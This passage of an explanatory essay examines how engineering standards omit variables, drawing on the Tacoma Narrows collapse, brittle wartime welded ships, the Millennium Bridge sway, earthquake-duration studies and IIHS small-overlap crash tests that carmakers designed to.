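Suppose the noise in the bridge's stress readings has a standard deviation of 15, and loads vary by about 1 tonne around the usual 2 tonnes per metre. The left side is 225 and the right side is 9n. With fewer than 25 lorries to study, the committee will predict stress better if it ignores load, even though load is the main cause of stress. This is a strong argument for short rules in fields where accidents are rare and data are scarce.

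Something similar can happen with plenty of data. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings at least 10 per cent better than its own system. *To Explain or to Predict?* describes how one of the leading teams tried adding details of each film, such as its actors and director. These details did carry information about what people liked, but they didn't improve the team's best models, presumably because the customers' past ratings had already captured most of it. The winning entry was still complex, though, because it blended many models.

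Psychologists have made a broader version of the case. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, reviewed research in which people and programs made more accurate judgements with less information and computation. Haldane and Madouros (2012), two officials at the Bank of England, applied the idea to financial regulation. They gave the example of a dog, which can catch a frisbee without working out the complicated physics of its flight. It only has to run at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. They argued that regulators should also use simple rules to deal with financial crises.

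The dog's rule ignores wind and spin, but it works because both change the angle the dog is watching, and the dog adjusts. A fixed limit on lorry length has no such feedback. Collins, in *The power of heuristics*, says Gigerenzer's work doesn't claim that simple rules do better in general, since only some of them will suit any particular environment. Haldane also wanted more than simple rules. According to Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, he offered banks simpler rules and lighter oversight in exchange for structural reform.

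The statistical argument has a similar limit. According to *To Explain or to Predict?*, leaving variables out tends to help when data are noisy or scarce, when the omitted variables have small effects or varied little, or when they are closely correlated with those left in. The last two conditions made the tank and lorry standards look sound. The inequality compares average errors on new cases that resemble the old ones. If loads later vary by 5 tonnes around the usual figure, its right side becomes 225n, and the committee should include load however few lorries it has measured. The committee would also care more about the worst lorry than the average error.

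### Designing to the numbers

So far the omitted variables have changed for reasons unrelated to the standard. A standard can also cause them to change, because it gives people a reason to improve the numbers it specifies but not to maintain the others.

Before the length limit, some hauliers in the bridge example ran 12-metre lorries with 24 tonnes of goods, which caused a stress of 106. The committee's formula, 10 + 8x, implied that shortening the lorries to 10 metres would reduce the stress by 16, to 90. But hauliers are paid to move goods, so they built shorter lorries with taller sides and still carried 24 tonnes. The stress fell by only 4, to 102, because each metre of length by itself adds only 2. The bridge was still overloaded even though every haulier complied. Lifeboats had the same problem when builders made them deeper to reach the required volume.

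This can happen without bad faith. Suppose tank makers can save money with a thinner protective coating, which lets corrosion rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Some makers switch, and their cheaper tanks sell better because customers can see the price and the certificate but not the coating. After a few years, most new tanks have thin coatings and three times the old risk at full pressure, perhaps without any maker knowing how much corrosion mattered. The committee couldn't have foreseen this from the calibration data, which came from tanks built before the standard gave makers this incentive.

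People disagree about whether short rules are more vulnerable to this than long ones. Kwak (2012), writing about the financial crisis, described supporters of simple rules as favouring a limit on a bank's total borrowing relative to its assets, regardless of how risky each asset is. They favoured it partly because it is "tougher to game". Others supported detailed rules like those under the US Dodd-Frank Act, which by then ran to more than 8,000 pages. Banks can exploit both kinds of rule. A bank that has reached a simple borrowing limit can still raise its expected return by swapping safe assets for risky ones. If the rule gives each asset a risk weight, the bank can look for assets whose weights are too low for their actual risk.

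A requirement is harder to evade when the specified quantity directly causes the safety it is supposed to measure. For example, a shipowner can't meet a rule requiring one lifeboat place per person without providing the places.

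## What have failures shown about variables missing from engineering codes?

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles an hour, according to STRUCTURE magazine, but the wind that morning rose from 38 to only 42 miles an hour (Griggs, 2022). Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so the bridge fell at about an eighth of the pressure it was meant to withstand.

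### Tacoma Narrows: strong enough but not stable

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen its deck. Leon Moisseiff, a leading consultant, replaced them with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, which helped cut the cost from $11 million to $6.4 million. According to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, the state's chief engineer objected, but the federal agency funding most of the project sided with Moisseiff.

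Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, the accepted method for calculating how a suspension bridge's cables and deck share a load. His design fully met the theory's requirements, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. Engineers of the 1930s stiffened decks mainly against traffic and changes in temperature. They checked that a bridge could withstand a steady sideways wind, but hardly considered that wind could make the deck move up and down.

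The new deck was unusually slender. The main span was 2,800 feet long and the cables were 39 feet apart, according to the first part of the history by Griggs (2022). The span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide and 350 times as long as its girders were deep. For many years engineers had followed a rule of thumb that the ratio of length to depth should be no more than 150. Eldridge's trusses would have had a ratio of 112.

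The old rule of thumb may have protected bridges in a way that deflection theory did not account for, because a deck deep enough to satisfy the rule was likely to be stiff in a wind. The old stress limits for buildings had similarly kept floors from sagging, although they did not limit sag directly. Bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design told WSDOT that a bridge built to it would still be standing.

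Engineers had encountered the missing variable before. Wind wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable against it. The last major failure of this kind before Tacoma was in 1889. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed this record and concluded that engineers had forgotten it.

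### Why the deck twisted itself apart

The deck had moved up and down in the wind since its construction, and engineers were still trying to control the motion when the bridge fell. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor studying the motion, filmed it that morning. At first the deck rose and fell 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock it suddenly began to twist 12 times a minute instead, one edge rising as the other fell. It eventually tilted as far as 45 degrees each way. About an hour later a 600-foot section of roadway dropped into the water, followed by most of the main span. The only death was a dog in an abandoned car.

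According to *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015), the *New York Times* blamed *resonance* two days after the collapse, and physics textbooks repeated this for decades. In resonance, an outside force pushes an object at the rate it naturally swings, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. Wind can do this because air flowing past a blunt object sheds vortices, or swirls, at a regular rate. But Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan showed in 1991 that the vortices would have formed about once a second, while the deck took five seconds to complete each twist. Five pushes in every twist would have opposed the motion about as often as they added to it.

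Billah and Scanlan's explanation was *self-excited* motion, in which the twisting of the deck changes the airflow in a way that increases the twisting. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce their account to a simple equation. If x is the angle of twist, and each dash means a rate of change over time, then

x″ + (b − a)x′ + ω²x = 0

Here ω sets the natural rate of twisting, b is the bridge's own *damping*, which takes energy out of the motion, and a is how strongly the wind feeds energy in, which depends on wind speed. The size of the swings is proportional to e^(kt), where k = (a − b)/2, so the swings shrink if a is less than b and grow if a is greater, because the damping is then in effect negative.

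Suppose, for illustration, that a exceeds b by 0.02 per second. Then k is 0.01, and the twist doubles about every 69 seconds. A twist of one degree would reach 45 degrees in a little over six minutes, even in a steady wind. Green and Unruh (2004), in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, compare this to blowing across the top of a bottle, where a steady stream of air also produces a vibration without any outside force matching its frequency.

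How fast the wind must blow before the damping turns negative depends on the deck. For this deck's H-shaped cross-section, a 2000 study by Allan Larsen put the critical wind speed at about

U = 4fB

where f is the rate of twisting and B is the width of the deck. With f at 0.2 cycles a second and B at 12 metres, U is 9.6 metres a second, or 21 miles an hour. The wind on the day was nearly twice that. The formula also shows the interaction that the static calculation missed. If a deck of the same shape had been half as wide again and had twisted twice as fast, it would have stayed stable up to about 64 miles an hour.

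Some researchers think the structure mattered more than the air. Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola modelled the bridge without wind and found that a large enough vertical motion can turn into twisting by itself. But in their model, something else has to start the vertical motion. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) simulated the air and the structure together, starting with the deck at rest. In the simulation, vortices first synchronized with one of the deck's natural vertical motions, so something close to resonance did play a part that morning. The twisting came afterwards and grew exponentially, and its rate and shape closely matched the 1940 records.

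The simulation's Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the air with its stickiness, was about 300 times too low because the real value would have taken too much computing. Song and colleagues argued that this mattered little, since air breaks away from a sharp-edged deck at the same place at either Reynolds number. Twenty years earlier, in the review *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, Scanlan (2002) had called the same argument mostly unverified when engineers used it to justify small wind-tunnel models.

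### From a calculation to a wind-tunnel test

The US government appointed three engineers to investigate the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) concluded that the bridge was well built from good materials and could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered. They blamed the failure on the bridge's extraordinary flexibility and its small capacity to absorb dynamic forces, and warned that the usual tests of rigidity against static forces might not apply to dynamic ones.

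The investigators had examined the deck, the materials and the film record, and a professor at the California Institute of Technology had tested a model section in a wind tunnel. Scanlan considered this test a key part of the report because it measured how the air's effect on damping changed as the model twisted. The investigators were less sure what had started the twisting, but thought it probably began when a band that fastened the deck to the north cable slipped. They doubted that extra stays could have made up for such a flexible deck.

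After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers turned to design changes and wind-tunnel analysis rather than replacing the static wind pressure with another single number. An advisory board of leading bridge engineers met from 1942 to 1954 to study the effects of wind, according to Invention & Technology. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck and open grates in the roadway to let air through. WSDOT writes that the government now requires wind-tunnel analysis, using a three-dimensional model, for bridges built with federal funds.

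Later engineers learned to summarise the tests with *flutter derivatives*, coefficients that relate the air's forces on a deck to the deck's motion. A full set for lifting, twisting and sideways movement has 18. Engineers measure them for each deck shape, then use them to calculate a critical wind speed. Scanlan reported that two research groups used these methods to predict the response of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge to well within 10 per cent. That is good evidence that the calculations can reproduce a model's behaviour, but it doesn't settle his question of whether a small model behaves like a full-sized bridge.

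### The ships that broke in cold water

In January 1943 the Schenectady, a new tanker that had recently finished its sea trials, broke in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon. The air temperature was 23°F (−5°C). Other welded ships built for the Second World War cracked at sea, in port or during construction. Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, counted 132 major casualties and more than 1,300 less serious ones between November 1942 and March 1946. At least 15 ships broke in two or were lost between January 1942 and June 1947.

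Shipyards bought steel to specifications that covered its chemical composition and ordinary mechanical properties, such as how much pull a smooth bar could take before it broke. Most plates from the broken ships had met these specifications, but the specifications left out *notch toughness*, the ability of steel to absorb energy at a notch without cracking. A notch can be part of the ship's design, such as the square corner of a hatch, or a defect, such as a gap in a weld.

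Notch toughness depends heavily on temperature, so the risk came from the combination of cold and notches. Steel at a hatch corner could be safe in warm water but crack in cold water, even though the same steel could be safe in the cold without a notch to concentrate the stress. Williams and Ellinger found that most of the fractures occurred between 30 and 40°F, and that none had definitely started above 56°F (13°C). Every fracture whose origin they examined began at a notch.

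Welding added to the danger because bad welds created notches and because it joined the plates into a nearly continuous sheet of steel. A crack is itself a severe notch, so in brittle steel it could spread from one plate to the next. In August 1943 the National Bureau of Standards pointed out that the tankers had no structural members oriented to stop such a crack, and suggested adding crack arrestors.

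Measuring strength at room temperature couldn't reveal any of this. Examining the loads couldn't either, because the fractures happened in weather ranging from calm in port to heavy storms at sea.

To find out what was wrong with the steel, the Coast Guard told repairers in November 1943 to send samples of fractured plates to the Bureau. By July 1947 the Bureau had received steel from 60 ships, and Williams and Ellinger reported tests on plates from 48 of them. They sorted the plates by whether a fracture had started in them, passed through them or ended in them. Plates in which fractures had started were notch-sensitive at the temperature of the accident, while those in which fractures had ended were generally less sensitive. The comparison was useful because both groups came from ships that had failed. Tests on only the plates where fractures started wouldn't have shown whether other plates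 were just as brittle.

### The Charpy test

The Bureau measured notch toughness with the *Charpy test*, which measures the energy a small notched steel bar absorbs as it breaks. A technician brings the bar to a chosen temperature, supports it at both ends and breaks it with one blow from a swinging pendulum. Williams and Ellinger usually broke four bars at each temperature and averaged the results. They defined a plate's *transition temperature* as the temperature at which this average crossed 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules).

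Suppose two plates are equally strong, but one has a transition temperature of 20°F and the other 60°F. The old specification would treat them as the same. In water at 35°F, the first is above its transition temperature and the second is well below its own, so a crack is much more likely to start at a notch in the second.

The 15 foot-pound line was based on a correlation, according to Pellini, an American fracture specialist. Certain levels of notch toughness seemed to separate the temperatures at which ships had failed from those at which they had not. The line was not derived from a theory of how much energy a ship's plate must absorb. It was in effect calibrated to the steel used in those ships, so there was no guarantee that 15 foot-pounds would mean the same in a different steel.

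The test was still a small addition that brought a large improvement. The wartime specifications had left out how steel, temperature and notches interact, and requiring steel to absorb a minimum energy at a stated temperature covered the part a steelmaker could control. Modern rules from the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members certify ships, require 27 joules in common grades of hull steel. The grades differ mainly in the temperature at which they must reach it: 0°C for grade B, −20°C for grade D and −40°C for grade E.

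Other measures, not the new test, ended the wartime fractures. A board appointed by the Secretary of the Navy reported in 1946 that changes to the ships' structure, better new designs and better work in the shipyards had together curbed the problem. The Navy Department's *Ships. Final report of board of investigation* (1947) made the findings public. The Bureau had recommended some of this in May 1943, when it advised shipbuilders to replace sharp corners with curves and to weld in a better sequence. The Bureau noted that most hot-rolled steels were notch-sensitive at low temperatures, and called these measures the obvious way to prevent similar failures.

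The board also found that dangerous stresses locked in the steel by welding, a popular explanation for the failures, had not contributed materially to them. It considered the ships' overall strength satisfactory and the basic method of calculating stress valid. As at Tacoma, the calculations had done what they were designed to do, but the board said that the existing specifications could not exclude notch-sensitive steel.

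In 1949 the Ship Structure Committee, an American body that coordinated research on hulls, reported that the failure of the Capitan resembled the earlier ones and further confirmed the board's findings. A better specification for new steel did not help ships already afloat. The Pendleton, a wartime tanker, broke in half in February 1952, about a month after passing a Coast Guard inspection. Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, notes that the tanker had run aground the previous July, damaging the section that later broke, so brittle steel may not have been the only cause.

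### The crowd on the Millennium Bridge

A new footbridge opened across the Thames in London on 10 June 2000. Tens of thousands of people crossed it that day, with up to about 2,000 on it at once, and parts of the deck began to sway from side to side. Many people had to stop or hold on to the railings. The owners closed the bridge two days later.

People walking at an ordinary pace take about two steps a second, and each step pushes down on the deck. British bridge rules at the time required designers to check for the vertical vibration this causes. But walkers also push sideways, left with one foot and right with the other, so the sideways force repeats about once a second. This force is small, and the pushes mostly cancel in a crowd that is out of step. The rules did not cover what happens when the deck's movement changes how people walk on it.

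Pat Dallard and colleagues at Arup, the firm that had engineered the bridge, described the investigation in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001). They had groups of people walk across the bridge, added more walkers in stages, and measured its response. On the north span the sway stayed small until there were roughly 160 people, then grew quickly with a few more. If the walkers had only added random pushes, the sway would have increased gradually as the crowd grew.

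Dallard and colleagues found that each person's sideways force was, on average, proportional to the sideways speed of the deck beneath them: F = kV, where k is about 300 newtons for each metre per second. A force in the same direction as the motion adds energy to it, so each walker cancels some of the bridge's damping. The crowd therefore acts like the wind in the Tacoma equation, except that *a* depends on the number of people instead of the wind speed.

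The critical number of people is the number that cancels all of the damping. The bridge's own damping coefficient is 4πcfM, where c is the *damping ratio* (its damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop it from swinging at all), f is its natural rate of sway and M is the mass that takes part in the sway. People near the middle of the span feel more motion than those near the ends, and so contribute more. If they are evenly spread and the span sways in a simple curve, their average effect is half of k. Setting Nk/2 equal to 4πcfM gives

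N = 8πcfM / k

With Dallard and colleagues' value for k, N is about 100 for a hypothetical span with a moving mass of 160,000 kilograms, a sway of one cycle a second and a damping ratio of 0.75 per cent. A hundred people weigh about 7 tonnes, a small load for such a bridge. Strengthening the bridge to carry ten times as many people wouldn't by itself raise N. Doubling the damping would double N, and with a damping ratio of 15 per cent the span would stay stable with about 2,000 people.

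Arup chose this remedy because stiffening the bridge enough to move its sway frequency out of the range of walking would have changed its slender design. Engineers added 37 viscous dampers, which work much like car shock absorbers, to control sideways motion. They also fitted more than 50 tuned mass dampers, which are weights on springs, mostly to control vertical motion. About 2,000 people tested the bridge in January 2002. It reopened the following month, and the sway did not return.

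The effect had appeared before on other bridges. Yozo Fujino and colleagues had described it on a Japanese footbridge in 1993, but the rules that the London designers used did not cover it. In 2001 revised British rules (BD 37/01) required designers to consider the risk if a footbridge's natural rate of sideways sway was below 1.5 cycles a second. This is a simple screening number, like the old ratio for suspension bridges, and a bridge above it usually needs no further study.

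### Did the walkers have to fall into step?

In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021), Igor Belykh and colleagues used mathematical models of how people keep their balance to show that the sway can begin while everyone is still walking at their own pace. This challenged the usual explanation, *synchronisation*, in which a slight sway leads some people to walk in time with it, their combined pushes make it larger, and more people then fall into step.

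In these models, a person on a moving deck adjusts where they place each foot to avoid falling sideways. Some steps take energy out of the bridge, but on average they can add energy, which acts as negative damping. Once there are enough people, the total negative damping exceeds the bridge's own damping and the sway grows. People may then fall into step because the deck is moving so much, but this doesn't start the instability.

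Under a standard that assumes synchronisation, designers might check only rates of sway close to people's normal walking rate. But if walkers can destabilise a bridge just by keeping their balance, it could become unstable at other rates too. Dallard and colleagues' formula doesn't require synchronisation, because it uses only the average force from each walker, and adding damping works under either explanation. However, their value for k came from particular tests and rates of sway, so it may not be valid for a very different bridge.

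### Why failures give no failure rate

These cases show how an omitted variable can make a compliant design dangerous, but not how often it happens. People study the Tacoma bridge, the broken ships and the London footbridge because something went wrong with them. Three serious omissions would be one in ten if standards had left out 30 variables in all, or one in ten thousand if they had left out 30,000, and the case histories would be the same in both situations.

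Many structures with the same omission survive. In the 1950s engineers tested model sections of several bridges in wind tunnels, and the original Golden Gate Bridge showed strong twisting instability, as the first Tacoma bridge did. The Golden Gate Bridge's owners added a horizontal truss around 1955, though Scanlan considered its stability only marginally acceptable even with the truss. The bridge is still standing, so a list of bridges that wind destroyed would leave it out.

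The ships are an unusual case because there is a count of the whole fleet. Of the 4,694 merchant ships that the Navy's board reviewed, 25 (about one in 188) suffered a complete fracture of the main deck or the bottom, and 26 people died as a result of structural failures. Cushing quotes these figures on the blog of a health organisation that the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser had founded, and wanted to defend the record of Kaiser's yards, but the figures are the board's own.

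At that rate, a serious omission can easily escape notice. If each ship had the same independent risk, a committee that followed 50 of them would have had a 77 per cent chance of seeing no complete fracture. It could reasonably have concluded from its records that the steel specification was sound. The rate applies only to one omission in one fleet over a few years, with most of the worst accidents in cold weather. It can't be used to estimate the risk for bridges, or the risk from another variable missing from the standards for the same ships.

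Case histories also overrepresent omissions that cause sudden, visible damage. Engineers who left epsilon out of their earthquake models usually overestimated the risk of collapse. This probably wasted steel and concrete, but buildings that are stronger than necessary don't prompt public inquiries. Slow damage can also go unnoticed if each owner repairs it separately and no one collects the reports.

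Hindsight also makes failures hard to interpret. After an accident, investigators know which variable to look for, and can often find an old paper or a record of a forgotten failure that mentions it. A committee writing the standard beforehand would have found warnings about many other variables, most of which never caused an accident. To estimate how often omissions matter, researchers would have to choose a sample of standards without knowing their safety records, list what each one left out, and follow everything built to them, including the structures that never failed.

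## Can testing reveal a missing variable before an accident does?

Testers can look for a missing variable by holding the specified one steady, changing another and seeing whether the outcome changes. Earthquake engineers have done this with computer models of structures to find out whether how long an earthquake lasts matters as well as how strong it is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American body, has done something similar with real cars. Its results also show how manufacturers respond once they know which conditions a tester will use.

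### Pairing long earthquakes with short ones

Building codes describe earthquake shaking mainly by spectral acceleration, the peak response of a simple oscillator such as a weight on a spring. A *response spectrum* gives this peak for many oscillators, each with its own natural period, the time it takes to complete one swing. The peak can be the same whether an oscillator reaches it once in a few seconds of shaking or repeatedly for most of a minute.

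Repeated swings may weaken a building, much as a paper clip that survives one sharp bend will snap after several. The effect of duration was hard to test because long recordings were scarce, and because long and short earthquakes also differ in strength and in their mix of fast and slow shaking. Large earthquakes in China in 2008, Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011 supplied many more long recordings. In *Quantifying the influence of ground motion duration on structural collapse capacity*, Chandramohan, Baker and Deierlein (2015) matched each long recording with a short one that had nearly the same response spectrum.

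To measure duration, they squared the ground's acceleration at each moment and added up the squares over the whole recording:

∫ a(t)² dt

They measured duration as the time this total took to rise from 5 to 75 per cent of its final value, which leaves out the faint shaking at either end. From more than 2,000 recordings of large earthquakes, they dropped those with weak shaking or made on soft ground, kept the ones that lasted over 25 seconds, and took no more than 25 from any one earthquake. This left 73 recordings, each in two horizontal directions, or 146 traces with an average duration of 42 seconds.

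For each trace they searched a database for a shorter partner, comparing spectral accelerations at 120 periods from 0.05 to 6 seconds:

error = Σ (Lᵢ − kSᵢ)²

Here Lᵢ is the long trace's value at period i, Sᵢ is the candidate's, and k scales the candidate so that the two averages are equal. The researchers allowed no k above 5 and chose the unused candidate with the smallest error. For example, they paired a trace from the 2011 Japanese earthquake with one from a 2004 earthquake, scaled to 74 per cent of its recorded strength. The short traces lasted 6 seconds on average.

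### How much less shaking a building could take

The first structure was a computer model of a modern five-storey steel frame, based on a building in San Francisco. Chandramohan and colleagues scaled each trace up until the model collapsed and recorded the spectral acceleration at that point as the frame's *collapse capacity*. Longer shaking reduced the median capacity by 29 per cent, from 0.92 g for the short traces to 0.65 g for the long ones, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

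The probability of collapse changed much more. ASCE 7, the American successor to the A58 standard, sets a level of very strong shaking for each site, which was 0.41 g for this building. At that level the frame had a 1.4 per cent chance of collapse in the short earthquakes and an 11 per cent chance in the long ones. Capacities varied about equally in the two sets, so the lower median for long earthquakes put more of them below 0.41 g. On a logarithmic scale, that level was about 2.2 standard deviations below the median for short earthquakes but only 1.2 below it for long ones.

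The goal for new buildings is at most a 10 per cent chance of collapse at this level, according to Haselton, Baker and colleagues (2017), who developed the standard's method for testing computer models against earthquake recordings. The frame meets that goal easily with short traces and narrowly misses it with long ones. The miss doesn't mean that the real building falls short, because Chandramohan and colleagues considered such long shaking unrealistic for San Francisco. A duration of 42 seconds is typical of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake 100 kilometres away.

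They also checked whether the paired traces differed in some other way that affected capacity. A trace twice as long as its partner reduced the frame's capacity by about 10 per cent on average, and one thirty times as long reduced it by about half. When they extrapolated this trend to pairs of equal duration, any remaining difference in capacity was too small to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that duration caused the reduction, although duration explained only 20 per cent of the variation between pairs.

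### Why ordinary design checks miss the effect

Designers normally run such models at or below the standard's level of shaking. A designer who ran this one at 0.41 g would probably not have noticed that duration affected the risk of collapse, because typical sway was much the same under long and short traces until one storey had shifted sideways by about 3 per cent of its height. Beyond that point the steel beams began to lose strength with each swing.

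Many earlier studies had also found that duration had little effect on how far buildings sway. Chandramohan and colleagues suggest that the models in those studies left out the loss of strength, or the way a leaning building's own weight pulls it further over. A computer test can only reveal effects that its model can produce, so those studies may have found little effect from duration because of what their models left out.

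Chandramohan (2017) found that weight can also make a frame *ratchet*, drifting a little further to one side with successive swings, and that this was as important as the loss of strength. Longer shaking gives both processes more time.

### Where spectral acceleration is still good enough

The second structure was a concrete bridge pier, which the team modelled using measurements from a laboratory test. Its capacity fell by 17 per cent under the long traces. The pier was simple enough that the team could change one property at a time. The drop grew to almost 33 per cent when they made the pier lose strength faster, and levelled off at about 8 per cent when they made it lose strength very slowly, which they attributed to ratcheting.

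Duration also mattered more for *ductile* piers, which could bend a long way before losing strength. A brittle pier collapses soon after it starts to give way, so it doesn't last long enough for the extra swings to matter. Modern codes encourage ductile construction for good reasons, but this emphasis may have made duration more important than it was for older buildings.

Spectral acceleration and spectral shape therefore remain a reasonable guide for brittle structures, for structures that lose strength slowly, and for sites where strong shaking is usually brief. They are also adequate for predicting typical sway at ordinary design levels. The effect of the rate of strength loss is less certain, because Chandramohan and colleagues noted that another team's study appeared to show a different trend, which they could not explain.

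Sites near *subduction zones* need more care. In these zones, one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another and can cause very large earthquakes. Chandramohan, Baker and Deierlein (*Hazard-consistent ground motion duration*, 2014) showed that using only short recordings for such sites can lead engineers to overestimate collapse capacity and produce unsafe designs.

Codes have been slow to include duration. The 2010 edition of ASCE 7 addressed it indirectly, by requiring engineers who used earthquake recordings to choose them from earthquakes of suitable magnitude. Two guidelines from the same period offered only qualitative advice on choosing recordings. Most designers use a simpler method, the *equivalent lateral force procedure*, which replaces the earthquake with a set of steady sideways forces. Chandramohan, Baker and Deierlein (2018) pointed out in *Accounting for the influence of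 ground motion response spectral shape and duration* that the version in the 2016 edition still accounted only for spectral acceleration, and they proposed a way to include duration. Bhanu, Chandramohan and Sullivan (2023) proposed another for New Zealand, which would adjust the standard's limit on sway according to how long the shaking is likely to last.

The 2015 study has limits that are reasons for caution about changing the codes. It covered two structures, both in computer simulations, and over half of its long traces came from two earthquakes. It also didn't estimate how long the shaking would last at any particular site, an estimate that a code would need.

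### From the full width of a car to a quarter of it

In a frontal crash test, *overlap* is the share of the car's width that strikes the barrier. The US government's test, which began in the 1970s, runs the car's full width into a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour. According to IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019), this test led to large improvements, but in the 1990s more than half of the frontal crashes that left a car needing a tow involved two-thirds or less of its front. In 1995 IIHS introduced a 40 per cent overlap test at 40 miles an hour.

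Most new cars eventually did well in both tests. In 2009 IIHS researchers examined serious frontal crashes of cars with good ratings in the 40 per cent test, and found that nearly a quarter involved only a small part of the front. They found this gap in the testing from records of people who had already been killed or badly injured. To develop a test for these crashes, Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues crashed three models of midsize car in 16 trials, which they reported in *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (2013).

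The test that IIHS adopted in 2012 kept the speed at 40 miles an hour but reduced the overlap to 25 per cent, on the driver's side. A given car therefore has the same kinetic energy in both tests, but at 25 per cent the barrier largely misses the parts of the front designed to crumple, so the force goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet.

IIHS published its first results that August, for 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal (2012) reported that two earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The footwell of one Lexus collapsed, and its cabin had up to ten times as much intrusion as the cabin of the Volvo S60, the strongest car. A Volkswagen lost its driver's door. In some cars the steering column moved sideways, and in the Lincoln the dummy missed the front airbag completely.

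The two IIHS tests differed in their barriers as well as in overlap. The older barrier was just over two feet tall and could deform, while the new one was five feet tall and rigid, according to Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*. The results show that a good rating in the old test didn't guarantee a good one in the new test, but they don't show how much of the difference came from overlap alone.

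The new test had gaps too. All 11 cars earned good ratings for injuries to the head, neck and chest, although people in similar real crashes often suffer serious injuries to those areas. IIHS thought one reason was that its dummy measured sideways forces poorly. Another was that real drivers vary in size and position, so a driver could be injured by something that narrowly missed the dummy.

Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s and used the results in its designs. A manufacturer could evidently find the weakness more than twenty years before any rating covered it, but had less commercial reason to fix it without a rating.

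Cicchino's survey, also for IIHS, suggests how strong that reason became. Among 158 Volvo dealers, S60 sales rose from 267 in the week before the results to 376 in the week after. But the week before was slow, and among the dealers who also gave earlier figures, sales after the announcement were only about 16 per cent higher than at the start of August.

### The side that nobody tested

Between the start of the test and 2016, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. To find out whether the front passenger had benefited too, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side at the same speed and overlap. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results.

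| Model, all rated good on the driver's side | Passenger-side rating | Did the two sides look different? | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | No | Slightly more |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | No | Almost the same |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | No | Slightly more |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | No | Substantially more |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | No | Substantially more |
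| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Yes | 10 inches more |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Yes | 13 inches more |

Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, found that greater intrusion was the main reason for the lower ratings. The Encore was an exception. Its structure held up equally well on both sides, but a dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. The Forester and the CX-5 both looked symmetrical, and stronger or slightly thicker metal can be invisible from outside, so inspectors could not have found every weak side by looking.

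Seven tests are a small sample, and IIHS chose models that had already scored well on the driver's side. Some of those scores probably involved luck, so a second test would likely give slightly worse results even if both sides were identical. IIHS thought that ordinary variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but such variation could hardly explain a difference of 13 inches.

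The RAV4's history is also consistent with Toyota responding to the rating. *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, says that the RAV4 was rated poor on the driver's side in 2013 and good by the 2015 model, but that Toyota had not made the same improvements on the passenger side.

For comparison, IIHS then crashed a RAV4 and a CR-V on the passenger's side at 40 per cent overlap, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left also use a 40 per cent test, but on the right side of the car, where their drivers sit, so a manufacturer selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran a test at 25 per cent overlap, and only on the left side of the car.

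This is strong evidence that manufacturers were designing to the test, but it doesn't show that they acted in bad faith or made passengers less safe than before. Many cars carry only a driver, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

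IIHS added the passenger's side to its rating rules (*Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol*, 2017). In 2018, it rated the Ford Escape poor on that side. Ford had reinforced the driver's side for the 2017 model but not the passenger's (*Latest IIHS Crash Tests*, The Truth About Cars, 2018). By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

### Do better ratings save lives?

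Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes. Drivers of cars with a good driver-side rating were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for cars rated acceptable and 5 per cent for those rated marginal, though the 5 per cent difference could have been due to chance.

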